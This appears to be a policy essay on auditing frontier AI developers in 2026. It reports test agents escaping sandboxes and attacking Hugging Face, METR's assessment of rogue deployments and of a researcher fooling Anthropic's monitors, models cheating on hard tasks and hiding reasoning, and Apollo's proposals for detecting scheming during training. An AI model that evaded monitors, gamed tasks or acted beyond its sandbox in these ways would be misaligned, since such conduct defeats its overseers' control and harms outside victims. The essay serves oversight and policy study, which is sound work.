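These risks are not a good reason to abandon such tests. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra depended on knowing how well the model could hack. But a company should contain a test at least as carefully as a product, and perhaps more carefully, because it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

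### The pauses that followed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a further step on 18 August, a pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. In a separate August post, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

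OpenAI also changed its rule for the most severe alerts, so staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert of 27 June might have ended differently under that rule if OpenAI had classed it as severe.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says most of that effort came before the July incidents.

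These pauses are more persuasive than a promise because they delayed models the companies wanted to sell. But the companies paused only after the damage was done, and they decided for themselves when to resume.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR had assessed what agents might do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which METR published in May 2026 as its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models.

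METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

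The motive METR had in mind was fairly mundane, since agents that faced hard tasks often cheated or deceived people to finish them, or to look as if they had. 80,000 Hours cites one programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made it hard enough. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

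A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and he disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. This result overstates the danger from the models of the time for two reasons. Monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Anthropic's best internal models could also barely distinguish 16 good strategies he wrote for evading the monitors from 16 bad ones.

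The July attack fits METR's findings quite well. OpenAI's agents had misused its systems for weeks while nobody was looking closely, but once OpenAI began a proper investigation on 19 July, it connected the agents to Hugging Face in about a day. The match isn't exact, because the agents were mostly still trying to pass their evaluation.

Participation in METR's Frontier Risk Report was voluntary, and the companies had some control over what the public could read. According to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to use.

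METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. That seems right for the risks described here. If a company's monitoring misses some of its computers, the gap is a danger whichever model is running on them, and the company may never mention it in the system card for a new product.

### The case for testing during training

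Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming. A scheming model can escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and if testers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Both may be true of the final checkpoint, but an earlier one may be worse at hiding its misbehavior or have reasoning that is easier to understand, giving testers a chance to notice the problem.

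Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test saved versions from different points in training.
- **Data inspections** look at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and at what it did to earn those rewards.
- **Process reviews** examine what the company noticed during training and how it responded.

A company that sees bad behaviour in a model during training will usually change the training and continue. This is reasonable each time, but a change may remove only the visible signs of a fault. If each correction independently has a 5% chance of hiding a fault instead of fixing it, the chance of at least one hidden fault after 20 corrections is 64%. The 5% is invented, and an outsider who sees only the final model can't tell how many corrections were made, let alone how likely each was to hide a fault.

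Anthropic has provided examples of what such a review might find. In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing comments to a "reviewer" who didn't exist and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to conceal its reasoning.

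An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training tasks that allow cheating can lead to more serious misbehavior. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks with this flaw. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more than it had before that training. Because the simulations imitated recent incidents, they don't show how often such a model would do this in other situations, but they support looking for the cause of this behavior in training.

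Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. No one has seen a model scheme in this sustained way in real use, so nobody knows whether the proposed tests would catch one. Apollo also plans to run these assessments itself and would benefit if they became standard. Its weaker claim, that someone should examine early evidence during training if it might disappear by the end, is easier to accept.

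### What earlier access costs

Companies have more to lose by admitting outsiders at this stage. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a clever training method. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. For a method, which an evaluator will remember, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

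Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but they might try harder if METR held unreleased models or details of how a company trains them.

The Irregular incidents raise a further objection to outside testing, because they happened after companies gave an outsider access to models with reduced safeguards. If more organisations run tests, there will be more sandboxes that someone can set up badly. This objection is strongest against letting outsiders run powerful agents on their own systems, and much weaker against letting them read training records at the company's offices.

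Testing causes less delay than one might expect, because outsiders can study earlier checkpoints while training continues. Only tests of the final checkpoint hold up the release. Outsiders still need staff to help them and computing power to run their tests. AISI, the UK institute, favours testing when risk is likely to rise: when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a company gives a released model new tools, or when outside research makes new abilities possible. This would take less staff time and computing power than constant testing, but the message board at OpenAI appeared in the middle of a training run, with no such milestone to prompt a check.

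### What release still adds

A company can switch off a model it has not released, as OpenAI did in July, but not one whose weights it has published. It can withdraw a model offered only through an app, but the model may have done a lot of damage before the company learns of a problem.

Release also brings in people who want to cause harm. In the incidents described here, nobody asked an agent to attack Hugging Face or the other victims, and the agents were mostly trying to get answers to a test. A criminal with the same model would choose targets for their value and continue attacking after the first success. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offered its first Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. That decision protected the public from misuse by strangers, but the later Mythos 5 incident happened at a firm Anthropic had chosen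 to test its models.

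## From passed checks to a justified claim of safety

When a company announces that red teams have tested a model and a board or committee has approved it, the public is invited to conclude that the model is safe enough to use. The argument works backwards from the release. If the model had a serious flaw, the testers would have found it and someone would have stopped the release. Nobody did, so the model probably has no such flaw. This is a valid way to reason, but it depends on five premises that companies rarely state:

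1. The system that testers examined is the one people use.
2. The tests would probably have exposed a serious failure.
3. The findings reached people who could stop the release.
4. Those people would have stopped it.
5. Nothing important changes afterwards.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises should be only 59% sure that they all hold (0.9⁵), if the premises are independent. The figure could be as high as 90% if the premises always fail together, or as low as 50% if no two ever do. These figures measure how far one can rely on the argument, rather than the chance that the model is harmless. A model that nobody tested properly might still be harmless, but the checks would not have made it harmless or shown that it was.

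### What would support each premise

To show that people use the version that was tested, a company can record a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also has to record the filters and standing instructions. Someone with access to the company's servers can later compare the record with the live system. Outsiders without that access can do no more than repeat some of the tests on the product, which would reveal a large difference but probably not a small one.

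Whether the tests would have exposed a serious failure depends on the number of independent trials, the judge's error rate and how often the same testers find a known flaw.

Dated records can show that findings reached the right people. A report that testers sent directly to a safety committee is better evidence than a manager's statement that he briefed the committee, because the report shows what information the members received.

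It is hardest to show that the committee would have stopped the release, since this is a claim about something that didn't happen. The committee's written powers show that it could have acted, and earlier refusals show that it sometimes does. A rule set before testing that states which result would block the release is stronger evidence, because members need less courage to follow it. But the company may be able to rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

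Evidence collected before a release cannot rule out important changes afterwards. The company can promise to repeat its tests after certain changes, monitor how people use the model, and give its safety claim an expiry date.

If a company published its complete test results, the argument would depend less on the board. Outsiders could then decide whether the results justified a release, without guessing what the directors would have done if the results had been worse.

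### How a safety case exposes the premises

A safety case is a written argument of this kind. It starts with a limited claim, for example that a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards, will not meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. The company divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and gives evidence for each.

A critic can then dispute the evidence, deny that it supports the claim, or show that the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones are true. Safety engineers call such objections defeaters. A good safety case lists the defeaters its writers thought of and answers them.

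Writing the argument down also shows where one reason would still support the claim if another failed. The company might argue that the model knows too little to help a novice, and that its safeguards would block the help anyway. If each reason has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if the same faulty grader scored the tests behind both reasons, one mistake could undermine both.

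Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case is useful only if somebody seriously tries to find flaws in it. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. An official review found that the safety case's writers had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

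### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, but they estimate the risk rather than argue that it is below a set limit. The first covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

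METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, an internal critique, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind one of Anthropic's capability rulings. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had never penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such penalties could have taught the model to leave that reasoning out.

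That checklist produced the most useful result, a correction that METR obtained without running any tests. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for specifics, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought some of the supporting claims were too confident. Even if Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, it might learn to recognise a test or keep quiet about a goal without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning training data or sabotaging safety research. METR rejected the suggestion that the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks was a sign of limited ability, since the two have little to do with each other.

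An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some and settled others in conversation, though METR also added new ones. On METR's advice, Anthropic gave the public more information about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

The review had gaps. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether those answers were misleading, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

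### The two reviews of 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the tests were artificial, and it knew of some milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

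Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some answers changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded its objection partly for this reason. Anthropic also admitted to problems with a test of covert sabotage. These problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

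METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so no number of such answers could show that the chance was very low.

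Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially gave higher answers, and four of them then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this statement. Following up only on the high answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure, because it corrects mistaken overestimates of the model but not mistaken underestimates.

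METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a key field of research.

Experience after release is a reasonable basis for estimating later risk, but it cannot justify the original decision to release, because it didn't exist then. Like the Nimrod's long flying record, it may also show only that nothing has gone wrong so far.

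The record of incidents can also be incomplete. In its March review, METR was partly reassured by weeks of public use without major incidents. Nobody yet knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked an outside organisation's machine during a test that January. The attack wasn't catastrophic, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it shows why METR was right to advise Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

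METR's reviews test whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claims about a model. They reveal little about whether the findings reached Anthropic's directors in time or what the directors would have done with them. Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review of automated research, though it didn't remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

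A body above management could commission a review itself. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. thezvi thinks the trustees should at least request one next time.

### Which laws supply the missing premises

Companies can abandon voluntary reviews, so one argument for legislation is that it would require them to continue. But most laws so far make companies describe their safety work and set no standard for it. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

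| Measure | Status | What it requires | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Testing, including adversarial testing; reducing serious risks; reporting serious incidents | Some testing, some monitoring after release, and a regulator that can restrict a model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | A safety framework, a report on each model and, usually, outside evaluators | Better evidence about the tests, which also reaches a regulator |
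| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework; reporting certain incidents; protecting whistleblowers | Mostly disclosure |
| California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by May 2027 | State criteria for designating expert verifiers | Better assessments, if companies choose to have them |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | More independent audits, if companies choose to have them |
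| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework; reporting incidents | Mostly disclosure |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Independent assessments of safety controls | Whatever each company agrees with its assessors |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the checks themselves. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them adversarially and document the tests, though their own staff may do the testing. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission can fine companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to release one.

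California's SB 53 gives the public and prosecutors a written framework to hold a company to, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Governor of California, 2025). The duty to report incidents is narrower. Companies must tell a state office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had been killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A company could therefore comply fully without telling the state about one of the most important failures of the year.

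SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a company pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit could find those controls adequate without establishing how the model behaves.

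Under AB 1405, auditors cannot review their own work or take on a client if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). They also cannot staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic might breach these rules if Accenture's embedded evaluation counted as an audit under AB 1405.

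The White House accord relies on the companies to carry it out. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord. The accord sets no penalty if their assessments are weak.

California may go much further. In November 2026, a state agency advised by four outside experts recommended mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), licensed verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, and the state could order a company to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could challenge it in court.

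These proposals would do a lot to get findings to someone who can stop a model and has no financial stake in it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. But the proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and the state currently has no power to stop a model.

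### California's suit against OpenAI

California is also trying to hold a company responsible after the event. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

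In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

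California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count them differently. The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also wants a court order forcing the company to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments.

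OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar incidents, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though hardly any competitors did. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't settle this one, but it shows that common practice is not always a defence.

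No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June and what they did about them. Outsiders rarely learn this about any company, and it would help show whether findings reach people who can act on them.

A lawsuit comes too late for the people a company has already harmed, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Still, the prospect of being sued may make companies more careful. SB 813 could give audits a role in suits over harm from AI, because an audit that meets the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this as possible protection for companies that have had an audit. An audit could also hurt a company's case if it described a serious weakness that the company then ignored.

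### Financial audits and aircraft certification

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Financial auditors follow detailed standards and give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, not on whether the company is a good investment. In the United States, a federal board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sometimes sue the auditors. An auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts, which makes it much harder for the company to raise money, but can't shut the company down.

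Companies pay their own financial auditors, just as AI companies pay some of their evaluators. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from other services to Enron than from the audit. Congress then barred auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than management, to hire the auditor. AI companies could have independent directors hire their evaluators without waiting for better tests.

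Aviation regulators have more power, because an airliner can't carry passengers until they have certified its design. Their target is no more than about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system in a billion flight hours. Engineers check this by calculation rather than by flying a billion hours, using the failure rates of individual parts and the backups between them. This works because they know a lot about how the parts fail. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a regulator that copied aviation's target would have no comparable way to check whether a model met it.

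Even certification, like an AI company's checks, depends on the design not having changed since it was assessed and on findings reaching the people who need them. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification, but two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had extended a system that could push the nose down automatically so that it also operated at low speeds. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator's staff about this change, which the staff needed to know about to decide on pilot training.

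After the second crash, the American regulator grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Under California's current safety laws, no regulator could do the same to an AI model. Aviation shows that this power is valuable, but also that a regulator may not use it in time if the company controls what the regulator learns.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The first objection is that the methods are immature. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly for this reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies facing conflicting rules. A law could also lock in today's tests just when models are learning to recognise them.

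This is a good argument against making auditors certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against having them check facts. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI to check which version the testers had, whether a monitor was running or whether a survey respondent answered the question. METR's most concrete corrections to Anthropic's work concerned facts of this kind. Audit requirements could start with such checks and add harder questions as the methods improve.

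There are also few qualified auditors. The same handful of organisations take part in most outside testing of leading models, and a sudden legal duty could lead companies to hire anyone with a certificate. California will treat licensed accountants as meeting some of AB 1405's independence and reporting requirements, although their training doesn't prepare them to judge a jailbreak test. Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that reliable demand gives people a reason to train for the work, and that the requirement could apply to a few large developers first. But training enough auditors would take years, so if a law required deep technical audits of every developer next year, the audits would probably be shallow.

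Auditors who depend on companies may also go easy on them. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member quoted by CalMatters, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Requiring audits by law would not remove this pressure if each company could still choose its auditor. The November recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. That would be a better solution, though a company might then get an auditor who knows less about its systems.

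The most worrying objection to compulsory audits is that they could create false confidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Official approval could do the same, especially if people assume that the auditors have ruled out every serious danger.

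AB 1405 tries to limit this by requiring auditors to describe the limitations of each audit, and SB 813 requires the state to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Most customers will never read either, but they already hear that companies have tested their models and that boards have approved them. Without audits, nobody would have checked those assurances. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

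There is a good case for requiring the largest developers to undergo narrow audits now. These would cover the versions tested, safety records, incidents and whether findings reached the people in charge. The auditor should report what it checked and what it couldn't, without declaring the model safe overall. OpenAI supported both California bills and has called for mandatory national requirements, so at least one major developer accepts compulsory rules in principle. It might object more to an auditor it didn't choose, or to a regulator that could act on the auditor's findings.
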